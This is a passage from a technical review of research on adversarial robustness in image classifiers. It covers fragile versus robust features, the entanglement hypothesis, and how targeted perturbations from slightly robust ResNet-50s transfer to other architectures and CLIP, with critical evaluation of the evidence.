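A high $\alpha_1$ does not guarantee that one function can be rescaled to approximate another. Suppose one function is $x^2$ and the other is $x^2$ for positive $x$ and $-x^2$ for negative $x$, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The input change that moves one output most also moves the other most, so $\alpha_1 = 1$. But no rescaling of the second function comes close to the first, because their outputs move in opposite directions on half the inputs. Liang and colleagues therefore add a second measure, $\alpha_2$, for whether the directions of movement correspond consistently, which is 0 in this example. This supports the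 preference for targeted perturbations over untargeted ones, since the direction in which the output moves matters as well as the distance.

They then extend the two measures from the single worst perturbation to a full set of perpendicular ones, and prove that the extended measures determine how closely the gradients of a linear function of one network's outputs can match the other network's gradients. If the functions are smooth enough, a close match in gradients also limits the difference in outputs, though possibly on a somewhat shifted set of inputs.

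The experimental support is weaker. Across five architectures transferred from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, a similar dataset with few labels, the correlation between $\alpha_1$ and the loss on the new task was −0.51. The sign is as predicted, but most of the pattern comes from two ResNets that did well on both measures. When the training data varied instead, accuracy on the new task rose from 45% to 82% while $\alpha_1$ rose only from 0.31 to 0.36, and the correlation was −0.06. None of these experiments varied the training ε, so they do not show whether adversarial training improves both kinds of transfer for the same reason.

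## Early 2021: whether fragile and robust features respond to the same patterns

Ilyas and colleagues had shown that networks use fragile features and that these features predict the class, but not what they respond to in an image. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (February 2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon argued that many fragile features respond to small parts of the same patterns that robust features respond to. The alternative was that fragile features respond to something unrelated to the object, which seemed possible because a small adversarial perturbation looks like noise to a human. The paper, which appeared a few months before *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, also contains an early version of the claim that a small training ε gives the most widely shared features.

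Springer and colleagues use "pattern" for the information that a feature responds to, and define it as a set of images, such as all images that contain a stop sign. They then sketch three types of feature:

- **Type A** features are robust and respond to patterns that a human would recognise, such as the shape of a whole dog.
- **Type B** features are non-robust and respond to a small but predictive part of such a pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose or the whiskers of a cat.
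- **Type C** features are non-robust and respond to artefacts of the dataset that predict the class but are independent of the robust patterns. A faint trace that one camera left in most of the dog pictures would be an example.

Their entanglement hypothesis is that ordinary networks learn many type B features and that adversarial perturbations exploit them. A perturbation that makes a network classify a picture of a dog as a cat might slightly alter the texture of the nose without changing the dog's outline. In a 2019 Reddit discussion of his paper, Andrew Ilyas had similarly suggested that higher-level features such as "eyes" might consist of non-robust ones.

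The three types are defined less precisely than robust and non-robust features. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that one feature may respond to a mixture of B and C, and they give no formal criterion for what counts as part of a pattern, so the hypothesis is only as precise as the experiment that tests it.

### Fragile features tested on robust images

Springer and colleagues trained a network that could learn only non-robust features, then tested it on images in which only robust features are informative. For CIFAR-10, they adapted the random relabelling of Ilyas and colleagues. They made ten copies of every training image, perturbed each copy toward a different class, and labelled it with that class. The perturbations had an $\ell_2$ length of at most 0.5. The same dog therefore appears under all ten labels, so its visible shape doesn't help predict the label. They call a network trained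 on this set a zero-robust classifier, because the correlation between robust features and labels should be zero.

Springer and colleagues made the test images by applying representation inversion to the test set, so each image is an altered seed that has its target's label. They made one set of these images for each of ten networks, which were trained with ε between 0 and 1.

Suppose the seed shows a ship and the target shows a dog. If the robust network recognises dogs by a pattern that includes the nose, the altered ship should contain something like a nose, and a fragile nose detector can respond to it. The altered ship should not contain a camera artefact that the robust network ignores. A network that had learned only such artefacts would score at chance, so a higher score would be evidence of type B features.

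They repeated the experiment on ImageNet-9, which has the same nine broad classes as Restricted ImageNet but with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They used ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and smaller ResNet-20s on ImageNet-9.

### The leakage objection

The argument fails if the zero-robust classifier has learned some robust features after all. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, had already raised this objection to the randomly relabelled training set of Ilyas and colleagues. In their reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate the problem with a single feature $f$ that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Let $t$ be the assigned label, 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", and suppose that a perturbation can move $f$ by 0.1. The feature is certainly robust, since such a change cannot reverse its sign. With random labels, it starts out uncorrelated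 with $t$. But the attack always pushes $f$ towards $t$, so afterwards

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) + 0.1\,t)\,t\big] = \mathbb{E}[f(x)\,t] + 0.1 = 0.1.$$

The robust feature now predicts the assigned label weakly, and a network can learn from it.

To measure the effect, Goh took the ten features of a robust linear classifier, which he could show by calculation were robust to changes of length 0.25. He trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only these features, and it scored 23.5% on ordinary test images. This is a lower bound, because more complex robust features might leak more. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. The total for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share. Ilyas and colleagues also tested random relabelling with perturbations from a robust network. These perturbations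 mostly lack fragile signals, but the result was still 25.2%.

The fixed relabelling rule of Ilyas and colleagues avoids the problem. If every cat is relabelled "dog" and every dog "cat", then $f(x)\,t = -1$ before the attack, and the attack raises it only to −0.9. When Goh repeated his measurement on the dataset with fixed relabelling, his classifier scored 6.81%, below chance.

Springer and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the negative-robust classifier, on images relabelled with the next class in the list. Any robust features it learns should lower its score. They argue that without type B features, the classifier should do worse than chance on the inverted images.

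### What the scores can support

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first row is for ordinary test images, and each later row is for images inverted on a network trained at the stated ε.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, zero-robust | CIFAR-10, negative-robust | ImageNet-9, zero-robust | ImageNet-9, negative-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8 | 21.9 | 49.2 | 38.3 |
| ε = 0 | 38.8 | 31.8 | 24.8 | 25.4 |
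| 1/256 | 35.1 | 15.8 | 28.3 | 18.8 |
| 1/128 | 26.1 | 14.6 | 30.5 | 18.4 |
| 1/64 | 27.2 | 16.6 | 29.3 | 19.2 |
| 1/32 | 26.2 | 11.3 | 27.5 | 20.2 |
| 1/16 | 23.3 | 11.1 | 24.3 | 23.2 |
| 1/8 | 22.6 | 11.0 | 24.2 | 23.6 |
| 1/4 | 22.1 | 12.8 | 24.6 | 21.8 |
| 1/2 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 24.4 |
| 1 | 21.4 | 13.2 | 31.4 | 23.7 |

For ε between 1/16 and 1, the zero-robust classifier scores 21–23% on CIFAR-10 and 24–31% on ImageNet-9, while the negative-robust classifier scores 11–14% and 22–24%. Springer and colleagues give chance as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on ImageNet-9. They conclude that at least some fragile features respond to the same patterns as robust ones.

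On CIFAR-10, the zero-robust scores are about what Goh obtained from leaked robust features alone, though he used ordinary test images. The conclusion therefore depends on the negative-robust classifier, which beats chance by only one to four points. This margin is too large to come from the choice of test images, since guessing on 10,000 images would give a standard error of 0.3 points. Variation between training runs is a more serious concern, because the tables don't report it and another negative-robust classifier might have scored a few points higher or lower.

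The classifier was also weak, reaching 21.9% on ordinary images, half the accuracy Ilyas and colleagues obtained from similarly relabelled data. A small margin on the inverted images may therefore reflect poor training as much as a shortage of type B features. At ε = 1/2, both classifiers kept about 36% of the lead over chance they had on ordinary images.

The scores also do not follow the expected order. Springer and colleagues describe the negative-robust classifier as above chance except when ε is large, and attribute the exception to the misleading influence of robust features. But on CIFAR-10, the classifier scores lowest at ε = 1/32 to 1/8 and does better at 1/2 and 1.

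Another difficulty is that "non-robust" means different things in training and testing. The training perturbations were up to 0.5 long, so the classifiers could learn any feature that a change of 0.5 can flip. A feature that withstands a change of 1/16 but not one of 0.5 counts as non-robust in training but as robust in the test images made at ε = 1/16. Such a feature would raise the score on those images even without entanglement between separate features. Only the test sets at ε = 1/2 and ε = 1 avoid this overlap, and the CIFAR-10 margin on those sets is three to four points.

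Even those two sets may contain some fragile signals, because adversarial training does not make every feature robust. Inversion copies whatever the robust network uses, including any dataset artefacts.

For ImageNet-9, where the margins look larger, 11% is probably the wrong baseline. Of the 203 ImageNet classes that Springer and colleagues list, 118 belong to the "dog" group, so about 58% of the pictures show dogs unless they rebalanced the data. A balanced set could not contain their roughly 200,000 training images, because the frog group has only three ImageNet classes, with at most 1,300 training images each. With 58% dogs, a classifier that predicted "dog" a third of the time, regardless of the picture, would score about 23%, close to the negative-robust classifier's score.

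The scores of robust networks also suggest an imbalance in ImageNet-9. On images made by inverting a standard network, a robust network should respond mainly to the seed, which is unrelated to the label. The robust CIFAR-10 network scored 9.9% on these images, which is about chance, but the robust ImageNet-9 network scored 41.9%. Two pictures drawn at random from the listed classes would fall in the same group about 37% of the time, which would explain most of that score. Per-class accuracies could show whether the negative-robust classifier beats chance on ImageNet-9.

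The experiment therefore makes type B features plausible, but the evidence is mainly a small effect on CIFAR-10. It cannot show that most fragile features are type B, or how much of a standard network's accuracy depends on them.

### Later evidence on fragile cues

A different experiment gives some support to the idea that fragile signals depend on the larger patterns around them. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one (ε = 1) on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The robust network correctly classified 2,140 images that the standard one got wrong. Filtering out the fine detail corrected the standard network on up to 31.8% of these, so fine detail had apparently caused those errors.

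They then combined the fine detail of these images with the coarse structure of other images, which both networks classified correctly. The standard network repeated its wrong prediction for the image that supplied the fine detail in only 0.17% of cases. When they reassembled an image from its own fine and coarse parts, the wrong prediction persisted in 99.9% of cases. A free-standing artefact of type C should have caused the wrong prediction more often when moved to another image.

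This evidence is indirect, however, because the cues point to the wrong class, whereas the three types describe features that predict the right one. Many of the 2,140 images may also be borderline cases whose classification almost any alteration would change. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of them from the set and added 873 others.

Much other work still treats the two kinds of feature as separate. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) bases its theory on separate sets of robust and non-robust features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses synthetic data in which robust features are strong and non-robust ones are weak and more numerous. Neither setup can test for entanglement, because both assume the features are separate. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes non-robust features as generally unrecognisable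 to humans and noise-like when isolated. This is compatible with type B, since a small part of a dog might look like noise on its own.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) suggests another way fragile and robust features could be related. It proves that, in a simplified setting, gradient descent learns fragile features by averaging, even though more robust ones are available. A fragile feature could then be a blend of several patterns, whereas Springer and colleagues picture it as a small part of one pattern.

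Some adversarial examples may involve none of the three types, all of which predict the class. The unlearnable perturbations in Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) are one case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates "adversarial bugs" from examples that exploit non-robust features. Entanglement could at most explain the examples that exploit non-robust features.

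### The first sign that a small ε is best

Springer and colleagues then asked which features different networks share. A robust pattern has many predictive parts, so one standard network might learn to detect a dog's nose while another learns its ears. Robust networks have to rely on something closer to the whole dog, so their features can vary less. The researchers therefore expected robust features to be more universal than fragile ones.

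To test this, they gave the inverted images to a network trained in the standard way on ordinary data. They reasoned that if only the source network's features are informative in these images, another network that classifies the images well must use the same or very similar features. The table gives the results in per cent, with those of a robust CIFAR-10 network for comparison.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust (ε = 0.5) | ImageNet-9, standard |
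|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1 | 86.5 | 94.8 |
| ε = 0 | 58.3 | 9.9 | 51.9 |
| 1/256 | 77.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 |
| 1/128 | 81.4 | 10.0 | 71.5 |
| 1/64 | 82.2 | 10.0 | 75.5 |
| 1/32 | 83.7 | 11.1 | 76.7 |
| 1/16 | 79.9 | 18.2 | 76.3 |
| 1/8 | 79.0 | 44.5 | 72.1 |
| 1/4 | 75.1 | 70.5 | 63.4 |
| 1/2 | 69.2 | 86.5 | 54.6 |
| 1 | 56.3 | 70.0 | 47.2 |

The standard ResNet-50 scored 58.3% on images inverted on another standard network. Its score peaked at 83.7% on images inverted on a network trained at ε = 1/32, then fell to 79.9% at ε = 1/16 and 56.3% at ε = 1. The pattern held in repeated tests with different initial weights, and accuracy on ImageNet-9 peaked at the same ε. For CIFAR-10 images, an ε of 1/32 permits the same average change per pixel value as an ε of about 0.2 on a 224-pixel image, and for ImageNet-9 the equivalent is about 0.1.

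Three-quarters of the rise on CIFAR-10 comes between ε = 0 and ε = 1/256. Springer and colleagues concluded that even very slight robustness can make a network's features much more universal. They suggested that accuracy falls at larger ε because the inverted images gradually lose type C patterns, which the standard network also uses.

One weakness of this inference is that an image inverted on a standard network still looks like its seed. The seed's features are almost intact and the signals of the target are faint, so the tested network may predict the seed's class even if it shares every feature that the inversion changed. Inverting a more robust network overwrites more of the seed, so accuracy could rise with ε even if the features are no more widely shared.

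Other results confirm that the seed matters much more for standard networks. Ilyas and colleagues also tried using random noise instead of photographs as seeds. This lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 42 points for new networks trained on images inverted on a standard network, but by about one point for those trained on images inverted on a robust network.

The seed's influence alone would make accuracy keep rising with ε, but accuracy falls beyond ε = 1/32. A more robust network also discards more useful information, so its inverted images contain fewer clues to the class. Together, these two effects could produce a peak at a small ε even if all the networks shared their features equally. Counting how often the tested network chose the seed's class would help separate the explanations.

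The score at ε = 0 is 58.3%, nearly six times the chance rate despite the competing signal from the seed, so two standard networks must have a good deal in common. Springer and colleagues instead treat this score as low and infer that standard networks tend not to share their features.

At ε = 1/64, the standard network identified the target's class in 82.2% of the images, while the network trained with an ε of 0.5 did no better than guessing. Nearly all the information that the standard network used was thus too fragile for the more robust network, yet two separately trained networks shared it. The results fit a narrower version of the claim that robust features are universal: the most widely shared features seem to withstand very small changes, but many of them would not withstand a change of 0.5.

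Every network in the CIFAR-10 comparison was also a ResNet-50, according to the main text (an appendix lists a ResNet-56), so the agreement could depend partly on their shared architecture. Architecture seems to affect which fragile cues cause a network to make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared the sets of images that only the robust network classified correctly. Between architectures, these sets typically overlapped by less than 15% (the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either). To compare networks with different architectures, Springer and colleagues switched from inverted images to adversarial perturbations.

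## 2021: perturbations made on a slightly robust network and tested on other architectures

In a small experiment in their February paper, Springer and colleagues found that targeted perturbations made on a standard network mostly failed on other networks, while those made on a network with an ε of about 1/16 succeeded far more often. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, which appeared in June 2021 and at NeurIPS later that year, centers on a much larger version of this test. In it, they asked whether the effect extends to networks with a very different architecture and to one with a different training objective.

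### How the test works

Springer and colleagues drew 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, one from each class. They gave each image a random wrong class as its target, using every class as a target exactly once. For each source network, they computed one perturbation per image without using the destination network. They took 300 gradient steps to raise the source network's score for the target class, using a randomly resized and cropped copy of the image at each step. They then counted how many of the perturbed images a destination network assigned to the target class.

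The main results use an attack budget of 16/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A change of this size is large enough to damage an image, but damage alone would rarely produce a success in this test. A network that labeled the altered images at random, or gave them all the same label, would output the target class for only about one image in 1,000.

In an untargeted test, a change of 16/255 can lower the accuracy of networks that have no weakness in common, because it can disrupt the content of the image (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*). In their tests, simple untargeted perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary networks in 6.2% of cases on average, while those made on a robust Swin-B, a newer network of another architecture, did so in 78.5%. They take this gap as a warning that the usual untargeted test can overstate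 how much networks share, and recommend targeted perturbations as one of several controls. When the perturbations had to make a network predict a chosen class, the same simple method on the ordinary ResNet-50 had no success on three newer networks.

The 2021 comparison made perturbations on ten ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues had released, with a training ε of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 or 5. It tested the perturbations on eight ordinary convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and build larger patterns out of local ones. It also tested them on four transformers, which cut the image into patches and let every patch draw on information from all the others. One of the transformers was ViT, the Vision Transformer, and two more, LeViT and CCT, combine transformer layers with some convolutions.

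The fourth transformer was CLIP, the image–text encoder described earlier, and it provides the test of a different objective. An ordinary ImageNet network learns to pick one of 1,000 labels, whereas CLIP learns to tell each picture's own caption from the captions of other pictures. Its score for a picture $x$ and the text for class $c$ is the cosine of the angle between their representations:

$$s_c(x) = \frac{u(x)\cdot v(c)}{\|u(x)\|_2\,\|v(c)\|_2},$$

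where $u$ is the image encoder and $v$ the text encoder. The class with the highest $s_c$ wins. A perturbation aimed at "teapot" therefore succeeds only if it moves CLIP's representation of the picture closer to the text for "teapot" than to the other 999 texts. CLIP's training did not use ImageNet's labels, and the source network never saw a caption.

### Success rates on twelve kinds of network

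The table shows the percentage of altered images that each of the ten destinations with published figures assigned to the target class. The first three columns of results use the logit loss, which raises the source network's raw score for the target class. The last three use cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which depends on the probability that the source assigns to the target. Once that probability is close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes very small, while the logit loss continues to raise the target's score.

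| Destination | Logit, ε = 0 | Logit, 0.1 | Logit, 1 | Cross-entropy, ε = 0 | Cross-entropy, 0.1 | Cross-entropy, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9 | 77.2 | 56.1 | 10.4 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 | 9.6 | 59.4 | 69.3 |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 | 4.6 | 45.8 | 66.6 |
| InceptionV3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 | 10.6 | 50.8 | 58.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.9 | 52.5 | 47.2 | 6.4 | 32.1 | 46.7 |
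| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 | 40.5 | 78.8 | 69.9 |
| NASNetLarge | 60.3 | 81.6 | 58.3 | 13.1 | 66.0 | 61.3 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 | 6.8 | 41.1 | 56.9 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 19.9 |

With the logit loss, training the source network with an ε of 0.1 raises the average success rate across the eight convolutional networks from 43% to 73%. The relative gains are much larger for the transformers. Perturbations made on a standard source almost never change CLIP's prediction to the chosen class, but those made on a source trained with an ε of 1 do so for more than a quarter of the images.

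Sampling error is small, with a standard error of at most 1.6 points for 1,000 images. Variation between training runs could matter more, because the comparison uses one released network per ε, but it would have to be very large to explain gains of 30 points or more that recur across destination networks.

Similarity of design doesn't predict the rates when the source is a standard network. ResNet50V2 is a revised version of the source architecture, yet it has the lowest rate of the eight convolutional networks at ε = 0, while DenseNet121 has by far the highest. At ε = 0.1 the eight rates are closer together, between 52.5% and 84.0%. This supports Springer and colleagues' interpretation that the standard ResNet-50 happens to share much with some networks and little with others, whereas the slightly robust one shares a good deal with all of them.

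Comparing ViT with CLIP gives a rough idea of how much the objective matters, because CLIP's image encoder is also a Vision Transformer. At ε = 0.1, perturbations succeed three times as often on ViT as on CLIP. At ε = 1, they succeed 36.0% of the time on ViT and 26.7% on CLIP. Some of the remaining gap may come from CLIP's training data, which also differ from ImageNet, and the test can't separate the effect of the data from that of the objective.

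### What a low rate means

Springer and colleagues infer from the low success rates for transformers at ε = 0 that transformers and standard convolutional networks learn largely different features. A low success rate is weaker evidence of different features than a high one is of shared features. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to logit raises the rate on Xception from 10.4% to 45.9% without changing either network, so part of the apparent lack of shared features comes from the search failing to exploit them.

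Later search methods find perturbations that transfer more often. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods, using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source and perturbations of up to 16/255. Perturbations found with the logit loss made an ordinary Swin transformer predict the target class in 13.4% of cases. This rose to 41.5% with a method that mixes features from other images into the computation during the search. An ordinary convolutional network and a transformer must therefore have more in common than the 2021 figures suggest.

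Zeng and colleagues also suggest that the failures may occur because the destination network focuses on a different part of the image. In one example, the perturbation placed the evidence for a marmoset in the lower part of a flower crown, where the source network focused, while a ResNet-50 focused on the lower right of the image. Two networks could have similar marmoset detectors and still disagree about this image. A targeted success rate is best read as a lower bound on what two networks share, and comparisons between sources are fair only if the search works equally well on each.

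High transfer rates also need careful interpretation. Zeng and colleagues used a slightly robust ResNet-50 to make perturbations meant to work on any image. When they stretched the contrast of the one aimed at "chickadee", a bird was recognisable. If such perturbations contain faint parts of the target object, other networks may respond because any competent classifier has to detect those parts. The networks would still share features, but that would be less surprising than if the features were invisible to people.

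### The best ε depends on the destination and the search

With the logit loss, success peaked at about ε = 0.1 on all the convolutional destinations and at roughly 0.5 to 1 on the transformers. The difference on ViT, between 33.4% and 36.0%, is too small to locate a peak on its own, but the success rate on CLIP more than doubles between ε = 0.1 and ε = 1.

Transfer success falls again as ε rises, and keeps falling at ε = 3 and 5. For DenseNet121 and NASNetLarge, the source network trained at ε = 1 is already worse than the standard one. Springer and colleagues suspect that very robust sources ignore many of the features that ordinary networks use.

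The peak at ε = 0.1 also depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, the average over the eight convolutional networks is 13% at ε = 0, 54% at 0.1 and 61% at 1, and the source at ε = 1 does better than the one at 0.1 on six of the eight. The best ε therefore can't be a fixed property of the features that networks share. The advantage of robust sources over a standard one is more consistent, since both beat it on all ten destinations with cross-entropy.

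### Adversarially trained destinations

Springer and colleagues then tested five destination networks that had been adversarially trained with an ε of 3, including a VGG16 and a DenseNet161. The perturbations could be about eight times as long, in $\ell_2$, as those used to train the destinations. Even so, perturbations made on a standard source didn't transfer, but success rose substantially as the source became more robust. An attacker or a researcher comparing features therefore needs a more robust source for a robust destination than for a standard one.

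*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found a similar contrast in a larger comparison of untargeted perturbations. The study made perturbations of up to 16/255 on four small architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, training each network both with and without adversarial examples. The larger networks that were adversarially trained averaged about 64% accuracy on unaltered images. Their accuracy fell to 48.1% under perturbations made on standard networks and to 13.2% under those made on adversarially trained networks.

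A source's robustness seems to matter less once all the networks have strong defences. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by how well they withstood direct attack, took sources from each tenth of the ranking, and attacked the other defended networks with nine methods. The correlations between a source's robustness and the success of its perturbations were between −0.5 and 0.5. With only about ten sources, correlations of that size could arise by chance, and a moderate relation could go undetected. The paper also compared defended sources only with each other, whereas the 2021 tests showed gains for robust sources over an undefended one.

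### Smaller effects on CIFAR-10 and with small budgets

Springer and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern on CIFAR-10. The convolutional networks they tested the perturbations on had started from ImageNet weights and then trained on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs. Some of their features may therefore come from ImageNet, which makes CIFAR-10 a less independent check than it appears.

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ResNet-18 sources, training three networks of each kind. The table gives the percentage of targeted attacks that succeeded at each of two attack budgets.

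| Destination | Standard source, 4/255 | Slightly robust source, 4/255 | Standard source, 16/255 | Slightly robust source, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.3 | 24.9 | 55.7 | 77.4 |
| VGG16 | 12.7 | 18.6 | 53.5 | 74.6 |
| InceptionV3 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 60.0 | 72.4 |
| DenseNet121 | 34.9 | 32.5 | 85.4 | 88.4 |

At the larger budget, the slightly robust source does about 20 points better than the standard source on ResNet-50 and VGG16, but only three points better on DenseNet121, where the standard source already did well. The reported error bars there are between four and eight points, so the DenseNet121 gain may be noise. At 4/255 the gains shrink, and the standard source does slightly better on DenseNet121.

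The attack budget mattered even more on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-50 sources. At a budget of 4/255, perturbations from either kind of source moved VGG16 to the target class in 2.1% of cases. At 8/255, the slightly robust source succeeded in 22.5% of cases and the standard one in 10.4%. They also found that the best ε depends on the dataset and the attack budget. The large effect reported in 2021 is therefore partly due to the large perturbations in that test, and features that only very small perturbations reach may be shared less widely.

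### Other sources and newer destinations

All the ImageNet sources in the 2021 experiments were ResNet-50s. Springer and colleagues say they were limited to networks that others had released because adversarial training takes a lot of compute. The experiments therefore show that one architecture learns features that others use, but not that every architecture would do so under the same training. The second dataset, CIFAR-10, consists of photographs of everyday objects, as ImageNet does.

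The closest repeat of the ImageNet test is by Zeng and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18 with an ε of only 0.01. With the logit loss, the ResNet-50 results compare as follows with those from an ordinary ResNet-50:

| Destination | Ordinary source | Source with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 9.1% | 26.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| VGG16 | 61.9% | 55.9% |
| Swin | 13.4% | 23.2% |
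| Average | 38.6% | 46.0% |

The average rose by four to nine points with all six search methods. Success on VGG16 fell with five of them, so this tiny ε doesn't help against every network. The two sources may also differ in other details of training. The slightly robust ResNet-18 averaged 35.4%, but there was no ordinary ResNet-18 for comparison, so the effect of robustness can't be determined from this figure. Zeng and colleagues also tested perturbations from the robust ResNet-50 on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. The target appeared among the returned labels for 6 of 100 images with the logit loss and for 26 with the feature-mixing method. This test also had no ordinary source for comparison.

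Awad and colleagues offer the best evidence from source networks other than ResNets. The next table gives the average accuracy of eight ordinary destination networks on the altered images. Lower accuracy means that more perturbations transferred. The same networks averaged 78% on unaltered images.

| Source architecture | Standard source | Adversarially trained source |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 28.5% | 23.6% |
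| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 40.0% | 28.2% |
| ViT-Tiny | 40.2% | 34.9% |

Adversarial training made all four architectures, including the transformer, better sources on average, and it helped in 27 of the 32 source-destination pairs. Three of the five exceptions involve close relatives: DenseNet121 to DenseNet201, EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7, and ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base. The standard versions of these networks may share fragile features that adversarial training removes. The MobileNet family doesn't fit this pattern, since adversarially training MobileNetV2 as the source lowered MobileNetV3-Large's accuracy from about 21% to 11%.

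These results only partly extend the 2021 finding. The perturbations were untargeted, so Wang and colleagues' objection about damaged images remains unanswered. The training bound of 2/255 in $\ell_\infty$ is also well above the range described as slight in this report. Still, the results make it less likely that the advantage of robust sources is limited to ResNets.

There is less new evidence about transfer to networks trained with a different objective. Swin and the other newer target networks in these tests are classifiers trained on labels, and Google does not publish how its service was trained. The claim that features are shared across objectives still rests mainly on CLIP, whose training captions often name the object in the picture, which makes them close to labels. A network trained on images without labels or text would be a harder test.

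## 2021: comparing internal representations, and the argument for shared features

Class transfer shows only that a perturbation has changed one decision, so in 2021 Springer and colleagues ran another experiment that compared the whole representation layer. They tested whether two images with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in another, which is called representation transfer here. This experiment is the main evidence for their argument that slightly robust networks learn widely shared features.

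### Matching one image to another

Take a target image $x$, such as a photograph of a lighthouse, and a starting image $y_0$, such as a photograph of a dog. A search on the source network looks for the perturbation

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/255} \|F(x) - F(y_0+\delta)\|_2,$$

where $F$ is the source's representation layer. To a person, the altered image $y = y_0 + \delta$ still shows a dog, but the source network now represents it much as it represents the lighthouse. Both $x$ and $y$ then go through a destination network. If $G$ is its representation layer, the result is the cosine similarity

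$$\frac{G(x)\cdot G(y)}{\|G(x)\|_2\,\|G(y)\|_2}.$$

A value of 1 means that the two representations point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

This is representation inversion with the added restriction that no colour value may change by more than 16 grey levels. The search is almost the same as the one for class transfer, but Springer and colleagues left out a step that blurs the gradient, because the altered images transferred less well with it.

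They drew 1,000 ImageNet images, no two from the same class, and picked 10 at random as targets. They altered each of the other 990 images once towards each target, which gave 9,900 altered images per source network. The source networks were the same ten ResNet-50s as before, trained with ε values from 0 to 5.

The method tests only whether each network represents two images similarly. How a network divides the information among its units doesn't matter, so there is no need to match units across networks. Earlier comparisons paired individual units or looked for a linear map between two layers, and Springer and colleagues point out that linear maps can miss non-linear relationships.

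### Results for ten destination networks

The table gives the average similarity over the 9,900 pairs, for the standard source, for the best source and for the most robust one.

| Destination | ε = 0 | Highest similarity | ε of the best source | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.462 | 0.594 | 0.1 | 0.404 |
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.1 | 0.333 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.284 | 0.510 | 0.5 | 0.321 |
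| InceptionV3 | 0.577 | 0.673 | 0.1 | 0.539 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.431 | 0.517 | 0.1 | 0.425 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.1 | 0.584 |
| NASNetLarge | 0.356 | 0.541 | 0.1 | 0.271 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.1 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.206 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.613 | 1 | 0.566 |

A slightly robust source beats the standard one on every destination, and the best values of ε are close to those for class transfer with the logit loss. The gain is smallest on DenseNet121, at 0.05, and largest on ResNet50V2, at 0.23. DenseNet121 was also where the standard source's class perturbations worked best.

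The averages cover 9,900 pairs but only ten target photographs, so another ten might give different averages. Since every source used the same ten, comparisons between sources should depend less on the choice of photographs than the averages do.

On six of the ten destinations, the source with an ε of 5 does worse than the standard source. Springer and colleagues attribute this, as they do for class transfer, to very robust networks discarding too many features. The attack budget may also contribute. Representations in a source trained to withstand changes of length 5 are harder to move, so a change of 16 grey levels may not bring the altered image close to the target even in the source's own representation layer. The published similarities are only for destinations, so we can't tell from them how much of the decline comes from poor matching at the source.

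Springer and colleagues call a network's features universal with respect to a group of networks if its representations transfer substantially to all of them, but they set no threshold for "substantially". On ViT, the best source raises the cosine similarity between the representations of the target and the altered image from 0.066 to 0.206, which reduces the angle between them from 86 to 78 degrees. Although the similarity triples, the two representations are still closer to perpendicular than to parallel, and most of the target's representation remains unmatched.

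They also mapped the destination representations with t-SNE, which places points on a plane so that near neighbours stay near. Images aimed at the same target should gather around it if the representations transferred well, whereas the ten altered versions of each starting image should sit together if nothing transferred. With a standard source, the images gathered by target only to a limited extent, except on DenseNet121. With slightly robust sources, they formed clear clusters by target on every destination, tightest at an ε of 0.1 or 0.5 for the convolutional networks and 0.5 or 1 for ViT and CLIP. The maps show that some information about the target carries over, but they're a poor guide to how much, because a small shift common to all 990 images with the same target could be enough to make them neighbours.

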